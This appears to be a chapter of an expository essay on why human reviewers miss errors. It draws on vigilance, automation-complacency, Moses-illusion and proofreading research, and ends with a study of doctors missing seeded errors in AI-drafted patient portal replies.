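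Thomson and colleagues (2016) argued that much of the apparent loss of sensitivity comes from the way researchers calculate it. As people become stricter about what they report, their hits and false alarms should both fall. But on an easy monitoring task, most people raise hardly any false alarms to begin with, so only their hits can fall, and this lowers the calculated sensitivity.

Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, the stream also included lures, the names of creatures without four legs, which led to more false alarms. Comparing responses to targets and lures showed that people became stricter over time about what they counted as a target, but no worse at telling the two apart. Luna and colleagues later found that sensitivity, the ability to tell targets from non-targets, appeared to decline only in people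 whose false-alarm rate was already near zero.

Critics objected that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the older evidence. *The vigilance decrement* agrees with the critics that some declines in sensitivity may be real, and recommends using better measures to repeat the comparisons between types of task. A recent experiment supports Thomson's side for at least one task, in which people respond to a continuous series of items. In *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline on that task to a shift in criterion.

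People may also stop paying attention for a while. As with the imaginary reviewer D, who left half of the outputs unread, this looks like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. McCarley and Yamani (2021) distinguished lapses from these other changes by varying the strength of the signals. A person with a stricter criterion misses more of the weak signals but still responds to obvious ones, whereas someone who has stopped paying attention misses both. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. But when other researchers applied the method to Luna's data, lapses explained what had looked like a loss of sensitivity.

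Lapses of attention may be the worst of these for review, because a reviewer who wasn't paying attention to a line won't have noticed anything wrong with it, whereas one who has become too cautious about flagging errors might still mention a doubt if asked.

### Exhausted or absent-minded?

These measures don't explain why people change during a watch. One account is that watching is hard work that uses up a limited supply of attention. Another is that repetition makes the task so routine that people stop thinking about it. Robertson and colleagues proposed the second account in 1997 and designed a task to encourage this kind of inattention. People press a key for every digit except one, so they only occasionally have to hold back. Those who reported more everyday lapses of attention made more errors on the task.

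*The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (Grier, Warm and colleagues, 2003) tested the two accounts. For 50 minutes, 64 students played the role of quality inspectors in an electronics factory. Every three seconds, a "part" appeared for a fifth of a second. It was a large green dot with a smaller dot on either side. In good parts, both small dots were 1 centimetre from the large one. One part in 20 was damaged, meaning that one of its small dots was 1.5 centimetres away.

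Half of the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The others followed Robertson's arrangement, pressing it for good parts and holding back for damaged ones. Grier and colleagues reasoned that if this routine made people mindless, they should find the work less demanding. But detection declined in both groups, and both rated their mental workload almost equally high. Both also reported more worry and distress than students who sorted playing cards.

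The experiment indicates that a long watch is not restful, but it does not rule out mindlessness. The students rated their workload afterwards, and their ratings may reflect the strain of staying with a boring task rather than the effort of inspecting each part. They also reported less engagement than the card sorters, as they might if they had mentally withdrawn. The card sorters worked for only four minutes, so some of the difference in stress may come from the length of the session.

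In the second group, but not the first, a student who drifted off and pressed nothing got credit for catching any damaged part that appeared. This may be one reason detection fell less steeply in the second group, though its members also wrongly rejected about 16% of good parts, compared with 3% in the first. Coding agents can differ in a similar way. If the programmer stops paying attention and does nothing, an agent that waits for approval stalls, while one that carries on unless someone objects proceeds with the error.

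Mackworth's observations fit poorly with the simplest form of either account. A telephone call restored detection, even though it gave people little rest. Urging people to pay attention didn't help, as it should have if they had merely stopped trying. *The vigilance decrement* lists several other possible causes, including mind-wandering, losing track of the goal and deliberately resting during the task. It concludes that no single theory will explain every case, and that several causes often operate together. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence, although it does little to predict how a particular reviewer will fail.

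### When targets are rare

Long watches usually contain few signals, so separating the effects of time and rarity requires an experiment that varies both. In a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The share of rows with a larger disc ranged from 2% to 36%. When targets were more common, people produced more hits and more false alarms, as they would with a more lenient criterion. As time passed, people became somewhat more reluctant to report a target, especially when targets were rare, but their sensitivity (d') stayed the same.

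Detection can also decline over time when targets are fairly common. In *Target Probability, Response Demands, and the Vigilance Decrement*, 56 people watched a stream of images and responded to any that stayed on the screen slightly longer than usual. These targets made up 10, 15 or 20% of the images, a much larger share than in most vigilance tasks, but people still detected fewer of them as the task went on.

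Part of the effect of time may come from people learning how rare the signals are. Craig (1978) proposed that people begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer until their reports roughly match the actual number. He found support for this in 30 published studies. Expectations can also persist after the rate of signals changes. *Vigilance and Target Detection* notes that people who first practise with frequent signals do better afterwards than people who practise with infrequent ones, even if both groups then face the same low rate. A reviewer who has just spent a month on a very reliable system might therefore be slow to adjust to an unreliable one.

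Modern research on rarity concerns searches such as looking for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in displays of overlapping photographs. People missed the tools much more often when they were rare.

Missing more of the rare targets can be a sensible response to the odds. Write p for the prevalence, and suppose that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, the criterion that produces the fewest wrong judgements is

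c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d'

Reviewers A and B in the earlier example had a d' of about 1.9. If half of the outputs are wrong, a reviewer with that d' makes the fewest mistakes with a neutral criterion and catches 83% of the errors. If 10% are wrong, the best c rises to 1.16 and the reviewer catches 42%. If 1% are wrong, the best c is 2.42 and the reviewer catches only 7%. At that prevalence, a reviewer who flagged outputs more readily would make more mistakes in total, because the added false alarms would outnumber the additional errors caught.

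When 1% of outputs are wrong and a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the neutral criterion is best again. A reviewer who treats both mistakes as equally bad will then let through far too many errors, even when rested and attentive.

### Stopping too soon

A change of criterion is only part of the effect. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes the usual pattern, in which hits and false alarms both fall when targets are rare, and people spend less time searching before they decide that there is no target. The shorter searches suggest a lower *quitting threshold*, the point at which a person gives up looking.

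A reviewer can miss an error by quitting early or by using a strict criterion, which means flagging only what they are fairly sure is wrong. Being more willing to flag errors might help a reviewer who reads the faulty last line of ChatGPT's sorting function and dismisses a doubt about it, but it would not help one who stops before reaching that line.

People can also look at a rare target and fail to recognise it, or recognise it and press the wrong key. *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015) describes experiments meant to separate these causes, using eye tracking during ordinary searches and rapid sequences of images. Because the experimenter controls the sequence, viewers cannot miss a target by ending the search early. The paper presents evidence that failures of perception contribute to the effect.

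How rare a particular kind of target is can matter, as well as how rare targets are overall. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players found items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but they found the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time in 27% of cases. The results come from a very large number of searches, but players risked only losing a game, and some of the rare items may have been harder to see.

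Cancer screening follows the same pattern. Mitroff and Biggs note in *The ultra-rare-item effect* that about 0.5% of mammograms show cancer, while fewer than 0.05% show one particular sign of it, a distortion in the structure of the breast tissue. Similarly, a programmer may find faulty code every day but see a particular type of security hole only once a year.

Players had little practice with the rarest items, so they may have missed them because they did not expect them or because they had never learned to spot them quickly. Unfamiliar errors in code and answers are often rare too, so if reviewers miss them, that could support the attention account of missed errors or only show the effect of low prevalence. A fair test would compare practised and unpractised types of error that are equally common in the material under review.

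### Who sets the pace

Most of these experiments used pictures, lights or simple sounds, and in the vigilance tasks the experimenter decided when each item appeared and for how long. Grier's students could not look at a part again after it disappeared, whereas a person reviewing code or a factual answer can reread a line, run a test or take a break.

Controlling the pace probably protects reviewers from some of the decline in detection over time, since even a short interruption helped Mackworth's observers. It gives less protection against missing rare errors, because reviewers can also stop reading whenever the output seems good enough. Visual search is a closer comparison here than Mackworth's task, since people who search a display for a rare target also decide when they have looked enough. But they know what the target looks like, whereas a reviewer may have to work out what the correct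 output would be before noticing that anything is wrong.

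## Do people check less when the machine is usually right?

A machine's past record is an obvious guide for a reviewer deciding when to stop checking. Relying on that record too much is called automation complacency. Psychologists studied it in the early 1990s using flight simulations in which a computer monitored the dials and people had to catch what it missed. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two such experiments with 40 people in all. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had described an experiment with 24 people that appears to be the first of the two.

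### Three tasks and a fallible computer

Participants did three tasks at once, in separate windows on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle in the centre of its window, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four temperature and pressure dials for occasional malfunctions. Each pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale, but during a malfunction it moved to one side and wavered there.

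Participants practiced doing everything by hand for ten minutes, and then a computer took over the dials. When it detected a malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault in four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch its failures, but also to concentrate on the circle and the fuel.

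Participants completed four sessions of three ten-minute blocks, with 16 malfunctions in each block. For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant through the first ten blocks. It missed two malfunctions per block for half of them (87.5% reliability) and seven for the other half (56.25%). For the remaining participants, it alternated between missing two and missing seven. In the last two blocks, it detected none of the malfunctions for anyone.

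In the first block, before anyone had seen the computer's reliability change, the groups did not differ significantly in how many of its failures they caught. In each of the other 11 blocks, people whose computer varied in reliability caught significantly more failures than people whose computer's reliability stayed constant. The variable group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant group's stayed low. When the computer stopped working altogether, the constant group improved but still did not catch up.

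The neglect would have been hard to see in the combined results of the person and the computer. In a high-reliability block, the computer corrected 14 of the 16 malfunctions, even if the person missed both of its failures. The combined results differed most between the two groups after the computer stopped working.

### What the difference does not come from

Both groups had the same workload and watched for the same length of time, so neither factor can explain the difference by itself. The total number of failures can't explain it either, because both groups averaged 4.5 per block when the constant group's two halves are combined. Parasuraman and colleagues also found that the two groups had been about equally good at the task by hand and responded equally fast.

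Surprisingly, among people whose computer had constant reliability, the share of failures they caught did not differ reliably between a computer that missed two malfunctions per block and one that missed seven. If people check less when a machine is more reliable, those with the better computer should have caught a smaller share. The experiment therefore supports the idea that people check less when reliability is steady more than the idea that they check less when it is high. But with 24 people on four schedules, each schedule had only about six people, too few to rule out an effect of how reliable the computer was. The less reliable computer also missed 7 of 16 malfunctions, so it can hardly be called "usually right".

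People had detected most malfunctions during practice, when they were doing the same three tasks and the pointers moved in the same way. This suggests that they did not miss malfunctions later simply because the workload was too heavy. But during practice, the experimenters had asked for equal attention to all three tasks, and people had no computer to handle most of the malfunctions for them. The comparison with practice therefore mixes the effect of automation with the effects of instructions and rarity. The comparison between the constant and variable groups avoids this problem because both received the same instructions.

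### Why the other tasks matter

In the 1993 article, Parasuraman and colleagues also report that when people's only task was watching the dials, they detected the computer's failures very efficiently, and it no longer mattered whether the computer's reliability was constant.

Another experiment in the 1992 report supports the same conclusion. In it, 18 people did the three tasks by hand, then with one task automated, then by hand again. When the computer took over the circle or fuel task, people spotted wandering pointers faster. They also spotted more of them, but this improvement fell just short of statistical significance, and the benefit faded with practice. The experimenters had also built small deviations into the automated task, and sometimes asked people afterwards how many they had noticed. People reported 50% of the deviations in the circle task, 40% in the dials task and 25% in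 the fuel task. They may have noticed some of the others and forgotten them.

These results show that workload affects how well people monitor a machine, but the workload here came from extra tasks that occupied people's eyes and hands and that they were told to put first. Each failure was visible for only ten seconds, so catching it depended heavily on how often people looked at the dials. If one look is enough to notice a wandering pointer, someone who looks every 12 seconds will catch 83% of failures and someone who looks every 40 seconds will catch 25%, even if both see equally well and have nothing to remember.

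A faulty line of code doesn't disappear after ten seconds, so a reviewer who is called away can come back to it. Competing tasks may therefore do less harm in code review than they did in the simulator. But a reviewer who approves a change and moves on also loses the chance to catch the error.

### A changing machine is not a changing sign

People found it hard to improve under varied mapping, where signs keep changing their meaning, but in the flight simulation they did better when the computer's reliability varied. These results are compatible because the signs in the simulation kept the same meaning. A wandering pointer with a green light always required a key press, however reliable the computer was at the time. The changes in reliability only affected how often people needed to respond.

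Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this result from an idea proposed by the psychologist Ellen Langer. She suggested that people form a fixed view of a device when they first use it, and that using it again in the same form strengthens that view. If so, a computer that performs the same in every block would confirm people's first impression, while one that keeps changing would lead them to keep an open mind. This would explain why people whose computer failed seven times in every block did not learn to watch more closely.

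A fixed view may not be necessary, however. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation of learning, built from simple connected units, that reproduces the effects of changing reliability, extra tasks, and handing control back to the person from time to time. This match does not prove that people learn in the same way, but it shows that ordinary learning could be enough to produce these effects.

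The variable group also did well without the long practice that automatic detection requires. They had encountered only about 18 failures by the end of the fourth block, whereas the search experiments used hundreds or thousands of trials. People under load can apparently catch an obvious sign they haven't practised spotting, if they keep looking for it.

### One failure in half an hour

Even the better computer in the flight simulation missed a malfunction about every five minutes. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could also be a problem with automation that is at least 99% reliable, but they did not test this. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996) came closer to testing it by having the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session. Participants did a simple monitoring task, a complex one, or the complex one alongside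 other tasks.

Among people with several tasks and people with only the simple task, more detected the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People with only the complex task detected it equally well early and late.

Competing tasks cannot explain why the people with only a simple task got worse. Their results look more like the vigilance decrement. But after 25 minutes without a failure, a person has both been watching longer and seen more evidence that the machine works, so the experiment can't separate the effects of fatigue or boredom from those of growing trust. A new experiment could separate them by showing people the same failure-free record before the session, or by making the machine fail early for some of them, and then testing everyone after the same time watching.

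### Failing to look and following bad advice

Complacency concerns how people monitor a machine that does a job. *Automation bias* is relying too much on a machine's advice. It can lead to an *omission error*, when people miss a problem because the machine did not point it out, or a *commission error*, when they follow a wrong suggestion.

A spelling checker can lead to both omission and commission errors. It doesn't mark "form" where the writer meant "from", so a writer who looks only at the marked words misses the mistake, which is an omission error. If it marks a correct but unusual surname and the writer accepts the "correction", the writer makes a commission error. A radiologist also makes a commission error by accepting a false mark that software has put on a mammogram.

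The two ideas overlap most in omission errors. Someone who misses a wandering pointer because the green light is on has failed to monitor the computer and has also taken the lack of a warning as a sign that all is well. People can make commission errors even when they do look. They may examine the evidence against the machine's suggestion and decide that the machine is probably right. Someone who does this has a stricter criterion, while someone who never looks is more like reviewer D, who approved half of the outputs unread.

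Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias. They concluded that the two overlap and that attention plays a central part in each. They found both in experts as well as beginners. They report that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, which they found in teams as well as individuals.

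Experts may still be less prone to these mistakes than beginners, because finding the effect in both groups doesn't show that it is equally large in both. An expert may rely too much on the machine and still catch many errors that a beginner would miss. "Cannot be prevented" is also a strong conclusion, since it can apply only to the kinds of training that researchers had tried. Letting trainees experience the machine's failures is different from giving them more practice or warning them to be careful.

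If the review is right about experts, people who know a subject won't necessarily use that knowledge. A pilot who can diagnose a fault immediately from the dials still has to look at them.

### When checking less is sensible

The definition of complacency includes a judgement, that someone checks less than they *should*. NASA's coding manual for aviation incident reports, which Parasuraman and colleagues quote, likewise refers to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But a missed failure does not show that the assumption was unjustified. Anyone who checks a reliable machine less than an unreliable one will sometimes miss a failure, and the time saved may be worth it.

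Write p for the chance that an output is wrong, h for the chance that a check will catch the error, L for the cost of letting it through and k for the cost of checking. Then a check is worthwhile when

p × h × L > k

Suppose a clerk checks the amounts that a scanner reads from invoices. A check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and an error that gets through usually takes an hour to fix.

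| Situation | Expected saving from a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner wrong on 12.5% of invoices | 6 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Scanner wrong on 1% | 0.48 minutes | 2 minutes | No |
| Scanner wrong on 1%, but an error costs ten hours | 4.8 minutes | 2 minutes | Yes |
| Scanner wrong on 12.5%, but each check delays urgent work at a cost of 7 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes | No |

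Under ordinary conditions, checking is worthwhile only if the scanner is wrong more than about 4.2% of the time. If it is wrong 1% of the time, a clerk who checks nothing will miss every error and still be making the best use of the day. A finding that people check less under load doesn't prove complacency either, as the last row shows. Load makes checking more burdensome, so a sensible person may check less.

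Checking also tells the clerk how good the scanner is, a benefit the sum leaves out. Suppose the clerk checks one invoice in 20, and a new invoice layout raises the scanner's error rate from 1% to 12.5%. On average, the clerk will process 200 invoices before catching an error, and 24 other errors will have gone through by then. A short run of correct results is also weak evidence that the scanner is good, since at that error rate it has a 26% chance of getting ten invoices in a row right. So it is sensible to keep checking some of a good machine's output, and to check more when its quality is likely to change.

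This last point gives an innocent explanation for part of the flight simulation result. People whose computer kept changing had more to learn from the dials, so perhaps they were right to look at them more often.

### How to recognise too little checking

Two findings from the flight simulation are nevertheless hard to reconcile with sensible checking. People whose computer missed seven malfunctions in every block had far more reason to watch the dials than people whose computer missed two, yet they did not detect a reliably larger share. The variable group also detected more malfunctions than the constant group while doing no worse at the circle or fuel tasks, which suggests that the constant group could have caught more without doing worse at those tasks.

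The second finding would be close to proof that participants checked too little if the other tasks had been measured precisely. But in the companion experiment, fuel scores varied so much from person to person that even automating another task did not reliably improve them, so a modest decline could have gone unnoticed. The experimenters also did not say how many missed malfunctions were as bad as a given loss of control over the circle. A participant following the instruction to concentrate on the other two tasks could reasonably have ignored some malfunctions, particularly as the simulation corrected each one after ten seconds.

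A better experiment would pay people for each task and charge them for each missed error, so that the researchers could work out how much checking earns the most. It would also record the checks themselves, by tracking people's eyes or making them open a window to see the evidence. Detection rates alone don't show how often people check, because a person can look at an error and fail to recognise it. People would be checking too little if they could have earned more by checking more often. The researchers could also raise the charge for a miss, since people who weigh the benefits of checking against the time and effort it takes should then check more often.

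The researchers would also need to ask people how often they think the machine fails. Someone who thinks it fails 1% of the time, when it actually fails 10% of the time, may be making a sensible choice based on a false belief, and accurate figures might be enough to help. If someone knows the true rate, has time to check and would benefit from checking, but still doesn't, there must be another reason. More time would help neither person unless it changed what they believed or where they looked.

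## Does knowing the material help a reviewer find errors?

How much familiarity helps a reviewer recognise errors depends on whether they know the subject, the particular text or the type of error. Knowing the subject helps less than one might expect. Familiarity with a text or a type of error can make some mistakes easier to find and others harder.

### Answering a faulty question

If someone asks how many animals of each kind Moses took aboard the Ark, most people reply that he took two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Psychologists call this the *Moses illusion*. Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981. They warned people that some questions might be impossible to answer, but people still answered about 52% of the faulty ones as if nothing were wrong, according to *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020). The illusion depended on the wrong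 name being similar to the right one. It disappeared when Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon.

When people answer a question that contains a mistake, they usually seem not to have noticed it, rather than noticing it and politely answering the question they think the experimenter meant. Reder and Kusbit told some people to answer literally and others to overlook small slips. Overlooking slips was easier. If people normally noticed a slip and then decided to ignore it, overlooking slips should have been harder, because it would take an extra step.

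Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the same idea by giving 200 Americans 40 multiple-choice questions online, half of them with a false premise. Every question included the option that it could not be answered in that form, which was the right answer to the faulty ones. Afterwards they checked what each person knew by asking, for example, which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. People gave the ordinary answer to 54% of the faulty questions, and to 52% of those where they knew the relevant fact, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

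If we treat these 200 people as a single reviewer, the hit rate was about 33% and the false-alarm rate about 2.4%. They could tell faulty questions from sound ones moderately well (d' of about 1.5) but rarely flagged any (c of about 1.2). With half of the questions faulty, a neutral criterion would have produced the fewest mistakes and caught about 78% of the false premises. The high c could mean that people had doubts and kept quiet, but they may also have read and answered the questions without ever comparing the name with what they knew.

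Money made little difference. In two further experiments with 613 students, some could win or lose 15 cents on each question, some 30 cents, and the rest nothing. On average, students with 30 cents at stake gave the ordinary answer to 7.8 of the 20 faulty questions, compared with 8.9 for those with nothing at stake. Those with money at stake mostly answered "don't know" instead, which cost them nothing, and the number of correct answers did not reliably change. A bonus for careful reviewing might likewise make people more cautious without making them better at finding errors.

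### Why people don't use what they know

Park and Reder proposed that people detect a false premise in two steps. They first check roughly whether the question fits what they know, and they inspect it closely only if something doesn't seem to match. In *The Moses illusion*, Song and Schwarz describe this as the best-supported explanation. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so a question about how many animals Moses took on the Ark passes the rough check, and people don't inspect it further. The same question about Nixon fails the rough check.

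Song and Schwarz also found that people caught more false premises when the question was in a hard-to-read typeface. But people also answered fewer of the questions that had no false premise correctly, so some of the gain may have come from their being more suspicious in general. A more recent account, *Moses Illusions, Fast and Slow* (2025), gives intuition a larger role in catching the mistake and treats the response as a competition between a correct intuition and an incorrect one.

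Checking statements only roughly makes sense in conversation, where people often misspeak and the listener needs only the gist. It is much less suitable for reviewing, but people seem to have trouble giving it up. A psychologist writing for The Conversation describes experiments in which people read stories containing false statements, such as that Saturn is the largest planet. When asked to judge each sentence for errors, readers caught about 30% of the false statements, though they knew enough to catch at least 70%. More than half of the errors they missed contradicted something they already knew, so teaching them more facts could not have helped with those.

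Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that people were more likely to catch a false premise when false premises were more common. This agrees with the experiments on rare targets, and means that reviewers are least likely to use what they know when the material is nearly always right.

### Experts in their own field

These questions were about general knowledge, which people may have learned at school and seldom used since, whereas specialists use the facts of their field all the time. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, therefore gave questions on both biology and history to graduate students from each field and asked them to watch for errors as they answered. One question asked in which US state the forty-niners were searching for oil (they were searching for gold, in California). A biology question from this line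 of research, quoted in The Conversation, asks how many atoms of oxygen water contains besides its "two atoms of helium" (they are hydrogen).

The students noticed more of the errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat those errors later. Each group did better in its own subject, so the result can't be explained simply by one group being more careful. But the students still answered some faulty questions in their own field, even when Cantor and Marsh printed the wrong words in bold and underlined them, so they probably hadn't skipped those words. Cantor and Marsh conclude that people, including experts, often judge truth by a shortcut instead of retrieving the fact.

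This limits how much an expert's long practice can be expected to help. In the search experiments, people practised responding to particular characters that were always targets. A chemist has practised using the fact that water contains hydrogen, not reacting to the word "helium". That word is correct in many sentences and wrong only because of the rest of the sentence, so in the experiments' terms it has a varied mapping, and even someone who knows the chemistry perfectly has to make the comparison each time.

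If the comparison takes effort, experts should make it less often when they are busy. Cantor and Marsh did not vary workload, so their results don't show whether this happens. Speckmann and Unkelbach cite work by Hannon and Daneman, who found that how easily people fell for the illusion depended partly on their short-term memory capacity and partly on how readily they could recall what they knew. This is only indirect evidence about workload, because it compares people with different capacities rather than testing the same person with more to remember.

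### Having read or written the text

Early experiments suggested that knowing a text helps people find errors in it, even though writers often complain that they can't see their own mistakes. In *Proofreading familiar text*, Levy asked how knowing a passage affects people's ability to see visual errors when they reread it. Levy and Begin then removed a possible flaw in the design and found that people detected errors faster and more accurately in texts they already knew.

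People who speed up by reading less carefully usually become less accurate, so the combination of greater speed and accuracy suggests that familiar text is easier to check. Levy and Begin's later experiments also indicated that readers still processed both the print and the meaning. Levy and Begin thought that familiar text most likely takes less attention to understand, which leaves more for finding errors. This is what we would expect from the attention account, although here readers save attention by knowing the passage rather than through practice with the errors.

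Daneman and Stainton (1993) tested the writers' complaint. People spent 30 minutes writing an essay about student life, and 20 minutes later they proofread an essay that contained errors. One error was "like" instead of "life" in "The best part of student like is socializing". Some people proofread their own essay. Others proofread someone else's, which they had either never seen or had already read in a version without errors.

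| What people proofread | How well they detected errors |
|---|---|
| Someone else's essay, after reading a correct version | Best |
| Someone else's essay, unseen | In between |
| Their own essay | Worst |

So some familiarity helped, but the writers' greater familiarity hurt. Daneman and Stainton repeated the experiment with a two-week gap between writing and proofreading. They concluded that the writers probably had difficulty because they were extremely familiar with the text, not because they had produced it themselves. A person who has just written a sentence can predict nearly all of it, and may read the expected word instead of the one on the page. Someone who has read the sentence only once understands it easily but can't recite it.

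*Automaticity as a Hidden Cost of Expertise* (Burgoyne, 2019) extends this argument to other skills, including driving and medical diagnosis. Practice frees attention, but it can also lead people to act on what usually happens. In proofreading, an overfamiliar reader may skip over an error or look at it without detecting it. Long practice made detection easy in the search experiments, but those participants had practised detecting the targets. A fluent reader has practised getting the meaning out of sentences, including slightly garbled ones, and small mistakes interrupt this less as it becomes more automatic.

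It is hard to say in advance how much familiarity is too much. When Burgoyne compared his first proofreading experiment with Daneman and Stainton's, he replotted his results on the assumption that his writers were familiar with their essays but not overfamiliar. If researchers can decide how familiar people were after seeing the results, the theory can fit almost any result, because they can explain a bad score by saying that people were too familiar with the text. Testing the theory requires a separate measure of how well people know the text. Burgoyne moved towards this in his next experiment, which added time to study the essay and a memory test.

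The benefit of a preview may also be smaller outside the laboratory. Daneman and Stainton's readers previewed a correct version, so they had something to compare the faulty essay with. A reviewer who reads a draft twice usually sees the same errors both times and might get used to them. The errors in the study were also slips that anyone who understood the sentence could recognise. Rereading may free some attention for checking a false date, but the reviewer won't learn the right date from it. Time away from the text also won't help writers notice a wrong date that they believe is right.

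### Looking for one kind of error

Knowing what errors look like should help a reviewer find them, but it also affects what else they see. In the search experiments, people who had just spotted one target often missed another. Similarly, *Inattentional blindness in medicine* explains that radiologists who notice one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others. Researchers call this *satisfaction of search*. The name suggests that searchers are content to stop once they have found something, but they might instead keep looking, mainly for targets like the first.

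People can miss even a large, obvious object when they are looking for something else, which is called *inattentional blindness*. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a test of this by Drew and colleagues, in which 24 experienced radiologists looked for lung nodules, small growths that show up as bright spots on a scan. Each radiologist examined five scans, which had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules per scan. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images.

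Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla. They spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked directly at it. In the flight simulation, by contrast, people could miss a wandering pointer because they seldom looked at the dial.

The radiologists were looking for bright nodules, so they had good reason to pay little attention to dark shapes like the gorilla. Their skill at the task may even have made the gorilla easier to ignore, but the experiment can't show this without a comparison with less skilled people doing an equally demanding search. It also doesn't show that radiologists miss 83% of the unexpected things on a scan, because a gorilla is not a disease and each radiologist had only one to find. Other studies have used medically important abnormalities, such as a large breast mass.

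Radiologists are also expected to notice things they weren't asked about. If a doctor orders a chest scan to look for pneumonia, the radiologist should also mention any lung nodule. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* points out that radiologists train to detect such *incidental findings*, may have particular search strategies for them, and don't usually find them by luck. In contrast, nobody had trained to find the gorilla. This difference suggests that a reviewer can look for several types of error if they know what the types are, but it offers little help with a type that nobody has thought of.

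### A specialist with a fluent text

Suppose a historian is checking someone else's well-written account of the California gold rush. The experiments with faulty questions suggest that she will find more factual errors than a biologist would, especially glaring ones. She is most likely to miss an error that fits the period and place, such as one mining town's name in place of another's, even though she could correct it immediately if someone asked her which town it was. Being told to concentrate will probably help her less than having to answer that question for each name in the text.

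A reviewer who did not write an account should be free of the author's particular blindness to its slips, and she should find more of them once she has read it through and understood it. But if she rereads it many times, or if it closely follows a story she has told many times, she may begin to read what she expects. The experiments tested only familiarity with a particular text, so the danger from a familiar story is a guess. A programmer who knows a codebase well could face the same danger when reviewing new code that looks like the rest.

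The errors a historian finds when she reviews a text also depend on which errors she expects. If writers in her field often get dates wrong, she will probably catch wrong dates but may miss a real quotation attributed to the wrong person. She would do better to read once for dates and again for quotations, if she thinks to check both. If a language model wrote the text, her experience with historians' mistakes could lead her to look for the wrong kinds of errors.

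## Which errors do people miss in AI-written answers?

Like the historian, doctors who check AI-written replies to patients know the subject. More than 100 health systems use language models to draft replies to the messages patients send through online portals. A doctor edits the draft and sends it, so the patient depends on the doctor to notice anything the model got wrong.

### Four errors in 18 replies

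For *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 patient messages with AI-written draft replies and asked them to edit the drafts. Four drafts contained *seeded errors*, which researchers plant to count how many people find them.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, one gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination, and one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

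In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*, 20 doctors missed, on average, about two-thirds of the four errors. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one doctor dealt with all four.

Between 35 and 45% of the doctors, or seven to nine people, sent each faulty draft unedited. But epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 13 to 15 people failed to correct each error, so four to eight doctors edited each faulty draft and left the error in. They had evidently read at least part of the draft. A clinic that counted edited drafts as checked would therefore overestimate how many errors its doctors were catching.

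Doctors missed omissions about as often as false statements. Out of 40 chances, they missed the false statements (a misspelled drug name and outdated advice) between 26 and 30 times, and the two failures to recognise an emergency between 28 and 30 times. We might have expected them to miss more omissions, because a false statement is on the page for the reader to react to. To notice that a reply ignores a blood clot, the doctor has to work out from the patient's message what the reply should have contained.

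With 20 doctors and two errors of each kind, the experiment was too small to detect a moderate difference in how often doctors missed each kind. If 13 of 20 people miss an error, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%. The errors also differed in other ways. The reply about the child left something out but also pointed towards a different illness, and a small spelling mistake is hard to see for reasons unrelated to medicine.

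Surprisingly, about the same number of doctors missed each error, though the errors were very different. Spotting a wrong drug name requires only careful reading, while spotting outdated advice requires current knowledge and recognising the two emergencies requires a diagnosis. If lack of knowledge were the main problem, doctors should have caught the wrong drug name much more often. Perhaps they had stopped looking for errors of any kind, as people tend to do when a machine is usually right. Biro and colleagues suggest something similar, noting that most of the drafts were sound. But every doctor saw the same mixture of good and bad drafts, so the experiment can't show whether a less reliable model would have made them more careful. It also can't show how many would have recognised the child's illness if they had written the reply themselves.

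### Less work, or less checking?

In a survey taken after the doctors had missed most of the errors, 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their cognitive workload, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues did not vary the workload, so the 80% figure is only the doctors' opinion of how the drafts affected it.

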